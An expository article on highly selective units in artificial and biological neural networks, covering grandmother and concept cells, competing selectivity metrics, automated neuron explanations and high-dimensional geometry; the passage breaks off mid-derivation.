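# Sparse, highly selective units in artificial neural networks and how they are learned

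## What selective units are and where the idea came from

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple elements (units, or neurons) that pass numbers to one another through weighted connections. Training adjusts the weights until the network does a task well, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. Nobody assigns roles to the individual units, but researchers who look inside trained networks find some, called selective units, that respond strongly to one kind of input, such as pictures of dogs or passages in French, and hardly at all to anything else. Neuroscientists found comparable cells in monkey and human brains, and much of the vocabulary for artificial networks comes from their long dispute over what these cells represent.

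### How a unit works

A unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products, subtracts a threshold and passes the result through a nonlinear function. A common choice of function replaces every negative number with zero and leaves positive numbers alone. For a unit with three inputs the response is then

y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ − θ)

where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and θ is the threshold.

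For example, a unit's inputs might measure, from 0 to 1, how much fur, floppy ear and wheel a picture contains. The weights are 2, 3 and −4, and the threshold is 3. A spaniel gives the inputs (1, 1, 0) and a weighted sum of 5, which is 2 above the threshold, so the unit's response is 2. A cat (1, 0, 0) gives a sum of 2 and a car (0, 0, 1) gives −4. Both are below the threshold, so the unit stays at zero. With the same weights but a threshold of 1, the response is 4 for the spaniel and 1 for the cat, so the unit is less selective.

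Researchers define a unit differently for different kinds of network. A convolutional network, a standard design for images, applies the same set of weights at every position in the image, producing a map of responses. Researchers usually treat this map, or channel, as one unit and summarise it by its average or maximum. A recurrent network processes a sequence step by step and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Each number in that list is a unit, and its value depends on all the input so far.

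Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which processes each token separately. The MLP contains a wide hidden layer, and an MLP neuron is one coordinate of that layer, taken after the nonlinearity. Each neuron has a separate value at every token, so a neuron that responds to French has high values across the tokens of French text. The vectors passed between blocks also have coordinates, but no nonlinearity acts on them one at a time, so there is less reason to expect any single coordinate to be meaningful.

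### Selectivity, sparse activity and localist coding

Discussions of selective units often conflate three properties. Selectivity is how far a unit's response to one class of inputs exceeds its response to all others. Activity is sparse when a unit is silent for most inputs, or when an input activates few units. A unit is localist when it responds more strongly to every member of one category than to anything else. The invented numbers below, for four units and nine pictures, show how these properties don't always occur together.

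| Unit | Three dogs | Three cars | Three boats | Selective for a class? | Silent for most pictures? | Localist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 | Yes (mean 7 against 2) | No | No |
| B | 6, 0, 0 | 6, 0, 0 | 6, 0, 0 | No | Yes | No |
| C | 11, 11, 11 | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10 | Barely (11 against 10) | No | Yes |
| D | 10, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

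On average, unit A responds much more strongly to dogs than to the other classes, but it responds less to the third dog than to any car, so no cut-off separates the dogs from the rest. Unit C separates them perfectly, but by a margin that a little noise would erase. Unit B does not respond to six of the nine pictures, and its responses do not favor any class. That result depends on the choice of classes. If the first picture in each group were a night scene, unit B would be a perfect localist unit for night. Several formulas reduce such comparisons to one number, and they can rank the same units differently.

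*Sparse coding* (Foldiak and Endres, 2008) distinguishes "population sparseness", where few units respond to any one input, from "lifetime sparseness", where a unit responds to few inputs. Lifetime sparseness doesn't guarantee population sparseness. Units B and D are each silent for two thirds of the pictures, yet the first dog activates all four units. In the extreme case, all the units in a layer respond identically, so each may be silent for nearly every input, but any input that activates one activates them all.

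The terms "localist" and "distributed" describe how a network represents a whole set of things. In a localist code, each thing has its own unit or group of duplicate units. In a distributed code, each thing corresponds to a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, stress that these labels make sense only relative to a chosen set of things. Their example is an early reading model with units for letters in each position and, above them, units for words. The letter layer is localist for letters but distributed for words, because "time" activates four letter units, each of which also serves other words.

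If the unit for "time" is deleted from the same model, the model can no longer recognise that word, because everything it had learned about the word was stored in that unit's connections. But the input "blur" also partly activates the unit for "blue", since the words share letters, and a researcher who saw only these responses might conclude that the word layer is distributed. Plaut and McClelland therefore distinguish between which units respond to a thing and where the knowledge about it is stored.

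Each kind of code has drawbacks. With N units that are either on or off, a localist code can represent N things and a fully dense code can represent 2 to the power N. For 100 units, that is 100 things against roughly 10³⁰. A sparse code with exactly five of the 100 units active already allows about 75 million patterns, so activating a few units per thing instead of one greatly increases capacity. Localist codes also generalise badly, because what the network learns about one item does not carry over to similar ones. However, Foldiak and Endres point out that a simple learning rule can attach a new output to a localist unit in a single trial, and that several localist items can be active together without confusion. Dense patterns become ambiguous when they overlap in time, a problem called the "superposition catastrophe".

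### From gnostic cells to concept cells

The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed highly specific cells in a 1967 book. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) traces the proposal to experiments by David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showing that cells at successive stages of the visual cortex respond to increasingly complex patterns. Konorski supposed that this progression continues up to cells for faces, hands, places and emotional expressions, which he called gnostic cells. He also drew on patients who could no longer recognise one kind of thing, such as faces, after damage to one part of the cortex. Within a few years, Gross's laboratory found cells in the monkey temporal cortex that fire selectively to hands and faces. Most face cells, however, respond to a variety of faces, though more strongly to some than to others.

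The popular name "grandmother cell" comes from a joke Jerry Lettvin told students at MIT around 1969. In it, a fictional neurosurgeon finds some 18,000 cells that respond only to a mother. He removes them all from Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel, who afterwards understands "mother" as a general idea but has no concept of his own mother. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells. Lettvin's story gives a single concept thousands of cells, although later critics often attacked the idea of one irreplaceable cell per concept.

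Researchers have never agreed on how to use the terms "grandmother cell" and "gnostic unit". In *Grandmother cells and the distinction between local and distributed representation*, Coltheart uses "grandmother cell" only for a unit that responds to one particular object and "gnostic unit" for one that responds to all members of a category, while Gross treats the two as virtually identical. Either would count as a localist unit, since many views of one person also form a category.

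In *Single Units and Sensation*, Horace Barlow (1972) argued that the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as possible "with the minimum number of active neurons". On this view, perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, rather than one cell or a large population, with each neuron representing a pattern of events about as complex as those a word can name. Barlow called these neurons cardinal cells, in contrast to the single "pontifical" cell that William James had imagined at the top of the brain, because there are many cardinals but only one pope. Barlow's argument supports sparse coding, but it does not require any one cell to identify a thing without help from the others.

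Recordings from human patients revived the debate in 2005, when Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues published *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*. They studied eight people with epilepsy whose surgeons had placed electrodes in their medial temporal lobes to find where the seizures began. This region includes the hippocampus and matters for memory. The team first showed each patient about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. Soon afterwards, they showed three to eight different views of the subjects whose pictures had evoked a response. They counted a response only if the firing rose more than five standard deviations above its resting average and included at least two spikes.

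The electrodes yielded 993 distinguishable signals, 343 from single neurons and the rest from groups of neurons that the equipment could not separate. Of the 993, 132 responded to at least one picture, and on average these responded to only 2.8% of the pictures. Fifty-one passed a statistical test for invariance, meaning that they responded to different views of the same subject. One neuron fired in response to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston alone, with about five spikes per showing compared with almost none at rest. It did not respond significantly to the other 80 pictures, which included some of Aniston with Brad Pitt. A neuron in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in costume as Catwoman and her written name.

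One signal responded both to the Sydney Opera House and to the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House. It also responded to the words "Sydney Opera" but not to "Eiffel Tower". The buildings' similar shapes might explain why it responded to both of them, but not why it responded to the words. Neuroscientists now call such neurons concept cells. They respond to one person or thing across pictures, names and other forms.

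### Why "one cell, one concept" does not follow

Quian Quiroga and colleagues explicitly declined to conclude that each neuron responds to only one person or object. Eight of the 51 invariant signals responded to two different individuals or objects, but six of those eight came from groups of neurons and might mix the responses of two cells, which weakens this evidence. The fact that the search found invariant signals at all is a better argument against one neuron per thing. A person recognises many thousands of things. If each neuron responded to just one of them, a set of 90 pictures would almost never contain the right one for any of the few dozen neurons within reach of the electrodes.

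Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, estimated the fraction *a* of all the things a person can recognise that will activate a given neuron. Based on 1,425 signals from 34 sessions, *a* most likely lies between 0.2% and 1%, with a mean of 0.54%. The medial temporal lobe has about a billion neurons, so at the mean value a typical picture activates some 5 million of them. If an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 objects, each neuron responds to between 50 and 150 of them.

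Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist who defends localist coding, suggested that those 50 to 150 stimuli might all show the same person. Plaut and McClelland replied that if every neuron stood for one thing out of U, *a* would equal 1/U, so a value of at least 0.2% would limit a person's entire memory to at most 500 things.

That reply is strong, but it doesn't rule out a possibility that Waydo and colleagues had themselves left open. The neurons may signal that something is familiar or recently seen, in which case the relevant U could be the few hundred things that the memory system is currently tracking, and each neuron might respond to only one or a few of them. Even then, millions of neurons would respond to each item. The estimate is also an upper bound on *a*, because electrodes miss cells that stay silent throughout a session and because the patients saw mostly familiar subjects. *Researchers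 keep rejecting grandmother cells* (2019) objects that the main evidence against such cells comes from tests with unfamiliar stimuli. That objection hardly applies to these recordings, which relied on celebrities and landmarks that the patients knew.

The pure case, a cell that reacts to a single concept in all its forms, has survived as an idealisation. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain*, Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin (2018) describe many such cells receiving the same preprocessed signal, which can have far fewer components than there are concepts. The researchers accept that real cells are messier, and that a cell can learn to respond to a second concept after a single exposure to both together. They ask whether the geometry of high-dimensional spaces makes such selective cells easy to obtain.

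### Units with one meaning and units with several

Researchers who study artificial networks describe the same problem in different terms. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as fur or legal language. A monosemantic unit responds to one coherent feature, and a polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated ones, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars. A monosemantic unit is not necessarily selective for one class, since a unit that detects fur responds to cats, dogs and bears. Sparse activity does not guarantee a single meaning either. Plaut and McClelland, who use the word "multiplex" for polysemantic, mention neurons in the rodent hippocampus that fire at entirely different places in two very similar environments.

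Superposition is a property of a whole layer. The layer represents more features than it has units by letting features share units. For example, two units whose activity can be positive or negative can represent three features with the patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point in directions 120 degrees apart. The reading for a feature is the current activity multiplied by that feature's pattern, entry by entry, and summed. When only the first feature is present, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative values to zero removes the error. When the first two features are present together, their readings are each 0.5 instead of 1. Sharing therefore causes little error as long as the features seldom occur together.

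A layer can have polysemantic units without superposition. For example, it could store two features in two units as the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each unit would then respond to both features, even though there are as many units as features.

Selective units are of practical interest because single units are the most obvious parts of a network to study. If each unit has a single meaning, researchers can list what each one detects and follow the weights from one to the next. They can also watch a unit to learn when a model is dealing with some topic, or switch it off to change what the model does. If units are polysemantic, a high value might mean a cat or a car, and switching the unit off affects how the model handles both. Researchers must then look for meaningful combinations of units, which are much harder to find because there are so many possible combinations.

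The question is easier to settle in artificial networks than in the brain. *Grandmother cells and localist representations* (2017), a review of the debate, reports that artificial networks often learn highly selective representations. An experimenter can record every unit in a network on millions of inputs, whereas the 2005 team had a few dozen neurons and half an hour. No finite test can prove that a unit responds to only one thing, but the experimenter can also delete the unit and see what the network can no longer do, to check whether the unit's striking response has anything to do with how the network performs its task.

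## How selectivity is measured, and why the measures disagree

A researcher who has recorded a unit's responses to a million labelled photographs must reduce them to one number to compare the unit with others. Half a dozen measures are in common use, and the same unit can score close to 1 on some and close to 0 on others. Part of the dispute over whether artificial networks contain grandmother cells arises because research groups have used different measures.

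### Measures that use class labels

Localist selectivity is all or nothing, since a single overlapping image disqualifies a unit. Recall at perfect precision is graded. It is the fraction of a class's images that activate the unit more strongly than any image from another class does, so a localist unit scores 1.

Precision depends only on the images that activate a unit most strongly. Bolei Zhou and colleagues took the top 60 images for each unit, asked people what the critical part of each image showed, and called the unit an object detector if more than 75% of the answers agreed. When the images already have labels, a researcher can instead count how many of the 60 have the most common label.

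The class selectivity index, which Ari Morcos and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares averages:

index = (class mean − mean of all other images) / (class mean + mean of all other images)

It is 0 when the two means are equal and 1 when the unit is silent for everything outside the class. Because the formula is smooth, researchers have also added it to the training objective to encourage or suppress selective units.

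Maximum informedness treats the unit as a yes-or-no test for a class. For a given activation threshold, recall is the share of images in the class that activate the unit above the threshold, and specificity is the share of all other images that leave it below. Informedness is recall plus specificity minus 1, so a unit that responds to the class no more often than to other images scores 0. The researcher tries every class and every threshold and keeps the highest value.

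These measures disagree even on a set of nine pictures. The table gives scores for the invented units A to D from the previous section. Precision is calculated over the three pictures that activate each unit most strongly.

| Unit | Responses to dogs | Responses to cars and boats | Index | Precision | Recall at perfect precision | Maximum informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 1 | all 2 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
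| B | 6, 0, 0 | 6, 0, 0 for each | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| C | all 11 | all 10 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | all 10 | all 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Unit C gets a perfect score on every measure that depends on ranking, but a very low score on the index, which depends on the size of the gap. Either assessment can be right. Unit C is sufficient if a later layer can apply a threshold of exactly 10.5, but unit A is more useful if the responses are noisy.

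The index depends only on the ratio of the two means. A value of 0.9 means that the average response to the class is 19 times the average response to the rest. A unit that is silent most of the time reaches this value easily, because its average response to the rest is close to zero. Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019), in *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, describe an extreme case in which a unit responds to only one image, from a class of 100. Its index is 1, the same as that of a perfect grandmother cell.

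A unit can also have a high index for several classes at once. Suppose there are 1,000 classes, and a unit has a mean response of 10 to ten of them and 0.5 to the other 990. For each of the ten, the mean response to the other 999 classes is about 0.59, so the index is 0.89. Real units behave like this. In one that Gale and colleagues examined, the index was 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, while the most common class among the 100 images that activated it most strongly was the orangutan, with 14 images.

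### The butterfly unit

The maypole unit is in AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012 that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Its success on ImageNet, a set of over a million labelled photographs, started the current era of neural network research. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) used AlexNet to compare the measures on a large scale. The study recorded how 5,210 units in the last three hidden layers responded to the 721,536 images that AlexNet classified correctly: 233 channels in conv5, a convolutional layer, 2,738 units in fc6 and 2,239 in fc7. Leaving out the misclassified images should, if anything, make the units look more selective.

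In fc7, 1,487 units, about two thirds of the sample, had an index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. No unit in any of the three layers was localist. The highest recall at perfect precision was 0.08, for unit fc7.255, which had an index of 0.9 and a precision of 0.97 for Monarch butterflies. At least one image of something else activated it more strongly than 92% of the butterfly images did.

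Another unit, fc6.1199, shows how such scores can coexist. Of the 60 images that excite it most, 59 show Monarch butterflies, so its precision is 0.98 and it qualifies as an object detector by Zhou's criterion. Its index is 0.92. But the test set contains 1,241 Monarchs, and the other 1,182 excite the unit less than those 60 images do. Its responses to Monarchs range from zero, for 72 of them, to its maximum of 95, with a mean of 39. Precision cannot reflect this spread because it is calculated from only 60 images, which cover at most 5% of the class.

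A lower threshold detects more butterflies, but it also admits more of the other images, which far outnumber them. The unit's informedness peaks at 0.82. Suppose the threshold at this peak admits 90% of the butterflies and 8% of the other images (0.90 + 0.92 − 1 = 0.82). That is about 1,120 of the 1,241 butterflies and 57,600 of the 720,295 other images, so about 98% of the images above the threshold do not show a Monarch. Gale and colleagues put the figure above 99%, a slight overestimate that does not affect their argument. Since 72 butterflies evoke no response, recall cannot exceed 0.94, and at an informedness of 0.82 this limits the figure to about 98.7%.

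However, the calculation reflects the rarity of Monarch butterflies as much as the quality of the unit. One image in 581 shows a Monarch, compared with about one in 53 of the images that activate the unit above the threshold. If half of all the images were Monarchs, 92% of those above the same threshold would be Monarchs too. AlexNet has to distinguish Monarchs from 999 other classes, so a later layer that used only this unit to identify them would nearly always be wrong, but later layers can use all 4,096 units in fc6.

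Recall at perfect precision, by contrast, is too strict. Each of AlexNet's 1,000 output units stands for one category, and the network chooses the category whose unit has the highest value. Gale and colleagues found that the output unit for goldfinches, one of the most selective in its layer, has a recall at perfect precision of only 8.4%, hardly better than the best hidden unit, although the network named every goldfinch in the test correctly. To give the right answer, the goldfinch unit only has to exceed the other 999 output units on the same picture, whereas a perfect score would require it to respond more to every goldfinch than to any picture of something else. After the softmax, a final step that converts the output values for each picture into probabilities, the same unit's score rises to 95.2%. So a score of 8% doesn't by itself show that a unit is useless for recognising its class.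 Gale and colleagues accept that localist selectivity and recall at perfect precision are too strict or too narrow, just as precision and the index are too generous.

These problems also occur in networks other than AlexNet. *Selectivity in Neural Networks* (Martin, 2021) compared measures across many kinds of model and found that the common ones bunch units together at the bottom or the top of the scale. *Selective Is Selective, or Not?* (Lado and Dobs, 2025) compared four ways of finding face-selective units in a version of VGG-16, a deeper convolutional network, trained to recognise both faces and objects. A version of the selectivity index, with a cut-off that requires roughly twice the response to faces, picked out up to 20% of the units in a layer. Two significance tests and a measure that accounts for the spread of the responses each picked out at most 3%. When Lado and Dobs treated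 whole channels as the units, the spread-based measure picked out the most, up to 35%. A claim that a fifth of the units are face-selective therefore means little unless it specifies the measure, the cut-off and the definition of a unit.

### Overlap with labelled pixels

A unit in a convolutional layer produces a map of responses, so researchers can also ask where in the picture it responds. Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses some 60,000 images in which people have marked the pixels belonging to over a thousand concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colors. It compares the region where the unit is strongly active with the region marked for a concept:

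overlap = pixels in both regions / pixels in at least one region

If the overlap exceeds 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for that concept. This threshold is low, since two regions of equal size exceed it when they share just 8% of their area.

Gale and colleagues took the units with the highest overlap for "bus" in three networks and tested them on ImageNet photographs, which have three bus categories. The best of them was in a VGG-16 network trained to recognise scenes such as kitchens and highways. Its mean response was 157.6 for buses and 15.2 for everything else, which gives an index of

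(157.6 − 15.2) / (157.6 + 15.2) = 142.4 / 172.8 = 0.82

But the unit's precision was only 0.53, so almost half of the images that activated it most strongly showed something other than a bus. Its mean activation could still be ten times higher for buses than for other images because only three of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are buses. The non-bus images at the top of the ranking are a tiny fraction of all non-bus images, so they barely affect the mean. The unit is still selective for buses, since a random sample of images would contain hardly any.

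The other two units did worse. The one from an ImageNet-trained GoogLeNet, another convolutional network, had an index of 0.52 and a precision of zero, meaning that none of the images that activated it most strongly contained a bus. Part of the gap with Network Dissection may arise because that method used a different image collection. Its score also depends on whether a unit is active in the right place when a bus is present, so a unit can score well and still respond strongly to trucks and trams.

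### Images synthesised to excite a unit

Activation maximisation creates an image to excite a unit instead of using photographs. The researcher starts from an arbitrary image and repeatedly changes it to increase the unit's response. Changing the pixels directly usually produces patterns that excite the unit but look like noise to people. Gale and colleagues therefore used a generator, a network that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a realistic image, and adjusted the numbers instead. Earlier researchers had published images of this kind, such as one for a unit in AlexNet that looks like a lighthouse.

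To find out how typical these are, the team made 100 images for each of 3,299 units and showed each unit's images as a grid to five or six of 333 volunteers. The volunteers said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common, and if so, named it. At least 80% of a unit's viewers saw a common object for 4.3% of the units in conv5 and 3.1% in fc6, compared with 59.3% in the output layer. For output units, the name nearly always matched the unit's category. For the few interpretable hidden units, the name matched the class of the photograph that activated the unit most strongly in only 34% of cases in conv5 and 23% in fc6. For one conv5 unit, the volunteers saw dogs and the most activating photograph showed a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest index was "monitor".

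The experimenters had told the volunteers to answer "no" if the images shared only a color, shape or texture, so a unit that detects stripes would have counted as uninterpretable. The result shows that few hidden units in AlexNet stand for whole objects, but not how many stand for something simpler.

### Detectors of what?

Gale and colleagues concede that how selective a unit must be to count as a "detector" is partly a matter of terminology. They suggest a moderate standard that requires some threshold at which the unit responds to most members of the class and hits outnumber false alarms. They object that the published detectors fall well short of even this standard.

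A more substantial reply is that the experimenter chose the classes, and the network may use others. For example, unit fc6.1199 might be an excellent detector of orange patches with black veins. Most photographs of Monarchs contain this pattern, but some show only closed wings or a distant insect, and a few photographs of other things contain the pattern too. Then neither the 72 Monarch photographs on which the unit is silent nor the other images above the threshold would be errors. Gale and colleagues themselves conclude that the unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in photographs of Monarchs than in other photographs.

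This reply is plausible, but it could be made about any unit, since every unit perfectly detects whatever excites it. It can be tested only if someone describes the feature first and then checks that description on new images.

### Reading neurons in language models

This kind of description is the normal method for language models, because ordinary text does not come with a list of classes. A researcher runs a lot of text through the model, collects the passages where a neuron is most active, and looks for what they have in common. This amounts to Zhou's precision method with an open-ended choice of label, and it has the same weakness.

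*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows that examining a neuron's responses to a single collection of text can suggest a clear but wrong meaning. The paper studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In a collection of questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 of the last layer asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets.

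To see how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained strong examples or a random selection. Both found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons, but for only 4 of 29 random sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four text collections. The annotators also found patterns for 27 of 33 random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of all the neurons.

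Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by the geometry of the model's representations. Sentences from each collection occupy their own region, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences in a region that are furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbors, so they resemble one another.

The "neurons" in this study were coordinates of BERT's final-layer output vector, not MLP neurons. They were unsurprisingly no more meaningful than random directions, but this doesn't show that MLP neurons are equally uninterpretable. The warning about strong examples still applies to both, as does the remedy of checking a proposed meaning on several text collections.

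### Explanations written and scored by machine

A model can have hundreds of thousands of neurons, too many for people to examine. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 instead. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4 was first given five 64-token passages that strongly activated a neuron, and it wrote a short explanation of the neuron. It was then given only the explanation and some text, and it predicted the neuron's activity at every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, where 1 is a perfect match up to scale and 0 means no relation.

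The team applied this method to all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. According to OpenAI's summary, over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. A low score can mean that GPT-4 missed the pattern, that the neuron is polysemantic, or that it responds to something people have no words for.

Even a high score is weak evidence that an explanation is correct. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited 300 of the explanations that had scored at least 0.8. For each one, they wrote sentences containing words that fit the explanation and searched a large body of text for other words that activated the neuron. The neurons responded to 64% of the words that fit, and the explanations covered only 50% of the words that activated the neurons. One neuron, supposedly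 for days of the week, responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and it also responded in a sentence about Philadelphia. Among these 300, explanations with higher original scores did no better in the audit (the correlation was −0.1). When the team swapped a neuron's value between inputs, they found little evidence that the model used the neuron for the concept in the explanation.

The original method could give high scores to wrong explanations because half of the test passages came from the neuron's strongest examples and half from random text. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000", with the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001". The explanation is wrong about one of the two years it covers, but the five strong passages all contain "2000", and the five random ones will almost never contain "2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance of detecting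 the error is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) examines whether 18 scoring methods can detect labels that are too broad or too narrow. Its simplest example is a neuron that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Of the pictures that activate the neuron, the share that fit the label is 1 for both "pet" and "animal", so this score cannot detect a label that is too broad. Of the pictures that fit the label, the share that activate the neuron is 1 for "pet", "dog" and "cat", so this score cannot detect a label that is too narrow. Network Dissection's score divides the number of pictures that meet both conditions by the number that meet at least one, and equals 1 only for "pet".

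They turned the example into two general tests. One removes half of the correct labels at random, and the other adds as many wrong labels as there are correct ones. A sound score should fall in both cases. Only five of the 18 scores clearly passed, among them the overlap score and plain correlation over a representative sample of inputs. Correlation over a mixture of strongly activating and random examples, which Bills and colleagues used, failed the test that adds labels. The failures mostly come from rare concepts. When a concept applies to one input in 1,000, adding as many wrong labels as correct ones changes hardly any of the labels being compared.

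The tests also apply to the measures for image networks. Precision among the images that activate a unit most strongly gives "animal" as high a score as "pet". (Oikarinen and colleagues call this measure recall, because they treat the neuron's activity as what is to be predicted.) The class selectivity index has the opposite weakness. For the butterfly unit in AlexNet, an index of 0.92 and a butterfly mean of 39.2 imply a mean of about 1.6 for all other images. If a random half of the butterflies lose their label, the mean of the labelled half stays about the same, and the 620 unlabelled ones raise the mean of the other 720,000 images by only 0.03, so the index remains 0.92. Informedness hardly changes either, for the same reason. Neither measure can therefore distinguish a unit for Monarchs from a unit for an arbitrary half of them, a serious limitation when the aim is to determine exactly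 what a unit detects.

### Recent doubts about the scores

Since 2023, much of this work has moved from neurons to the features of sparse autoencoders, networks trained to represent a layer's activity with many rarely active features. Researchers still use similar scoring methods, but have added others, including detection and fuzzing. In detection, a language model uses a feature's explanation to predict which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, the model receives passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. For neurons with several meanings, *NeuronScope* (2026) still uses the correlation between predicted and actual activity, but computes it on its own held-out text.

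van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether such scores are even repeatable. They scored about 250 features in each of two language models while varying the text collection, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the explanations and the wording. Rewording an explanation made little difference to the correlation score. A new draw from the same text, however, reshuffled the features completely: the ten that scored best on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as often as chance would predict. Average scores stayed fairly stable throughout, so a researcher who looked only at averages would not have noticed. A feature may legitimately score differently on novels and on computer code, but that cannot explain instability between two draws from one source. The practical consequence is that a single score says little about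 a single feature.

A more basic problem is that a score can be high for reasons unrelated to the explanation. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked for rules that ignore the explanation and exploit only how a test is constructed. In OpenAI's data for GPT-2 XL, the passages that activate each neuron most strongly come first. A rule that predicts activity throughout the first five passages and none afterwards reached a correlation of 0.227 on a sample of 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4 using the explanations.

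The fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for inspecting features, have a similar flaw. The passages that activate a feature are windows of 17 tokens, and in 91% of them the strongest response is on the middle token. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token is marked gave an accuracy of 0.979, averaged over the passages that do and don't activate the feature, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations. Chen had to reconstruct the positions of the marks from the website's code, but a rule that only counts the marks, and so doesn't depend on their positions, still reached 0.969.

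The language models may not have used the same shortcuts, since they rarely followed the middle-token rule in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. The explanations also carry some information. Chen built further tests from ordinary text cut at random points, so that a token's position gave no clue to the answer. On these tests, one scoring model reached a correlation of 0.331 with each feature's own explanation and 0.013 with another feature's explanation. An open model with 8 billion parameters reached 0.194 and 0.019. Chen therefore recommends publishing every score next to the best result that a rule can achieve on the same test without the explanation.

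## Why one neuron can single out one stimulus among thousands

Gale and colleagues found no localist unit in the last three hidden layers of AlexNet. But a neuron with enough inputs can pick out almost any single stimulus, as opposed to a class, and ignore a thousand others. Any of the others could match by accident, but the geometry of high-dimensional spaces makes such matches very rare.

### Balls, angles and caps

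A stimulus with n input values is a point in n-dimensional space, so a picture with 1,000 grey pixels is a point in 1,000 dimensions. The length of a stimulus is its distance from the origin, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values. The unit ball is the set of all points with length 1 or less.

Nearly all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies close to its surface. Shrinking a ball in n dimensions to 0.9 of its radius multiplies its volume by 0.9ⁿ. In three dimensions the smaller ball still holds 73% of the volume, but in 100 dimensions it holds only 0.003%. A random point in a 100-dimensional ball of radius 1 is therefore almost certainly between 0.9 and 1 from the center. Mathematicians call such effects concentration of measure.

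Random directions are also nearly perpendicular. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and for vectors of length 1 it equals the cosine of the angle between them. If we turn the axes so that the first one points along one of the vectors, the inner product is the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's n coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n and a typical coordinate is about 1/√n in size. In 100 dimensions that is 0.1, which corresponds to an angle about 6 degrees away from a right angle. Gorban and Tyukin (2018) state more precisely in *Blessing of dimensionality* that the inner product lies between −ε and ε with a probability of at least 1 − 2exp(−nε²/2). For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 98.7%.

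The third fact concerns the cap that a flat cut removes from the ball. Suppose the cutting plane lies at a distance h from the centre. (In n dimensions, the "plane" itself has n − 1 dimensions.) Take any point in the cap, at a height s above the plane and a distance d from the cap's axis. Because the point belongs to the unit ball, (h + s)² + d² ≤ 1, and therefore

s² + d² ≤ 1 − h² − 2hs ≤ 1 − h²

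So the whole cap fits inside a half-ball of radius √(1 − h²) that sits on the plane, and its share of the ball's volume is at most

½(1 − h²)^(n/2)

For a cut halfway between the centre and the surface (h = 0.5), this bound is 32% in three dimensions, where the true share is 16%, and about 3 in 10 million in 100 dimensions.

### One neuron as one flat cut

*High-dimensional brain* (Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues, 2017) applied the cap bound to a model neuron with n inputs, which fires when the inner product of its weights w and the stimulus x exceeds its threshold θ. The inner product equals the length of the weight vector, ‖w‖, multiplied by how far x extends in the direction of w. The neuron therefore fires exactly when x lies beyond a plane perpendicular to w, at a distance of θ/‖w‖ from the origin. If all the stimuli lie in the unit ball, those that make the neuron fire lie in a cap of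 that ball.

Suppose the neuron fires for one relevant stimulus and should ignore M background stimuli. Theorem 1 of the paper assumes that all of these are independent random points, spread evenly through the unit ball, and that θ lies between 0 and ‖w‖. The weights may depend on the relevant stimulus but not on the background. The chance that a given background stimulus excites the neuron is the cap's share of the volume, which is at most ½(1 − θ²/‖w‖²)^(n/2). The neuron ignores that stimulus with a probability of at least 1 minus this quantity. Since the background stimuli are independent, the probabilities multiply:

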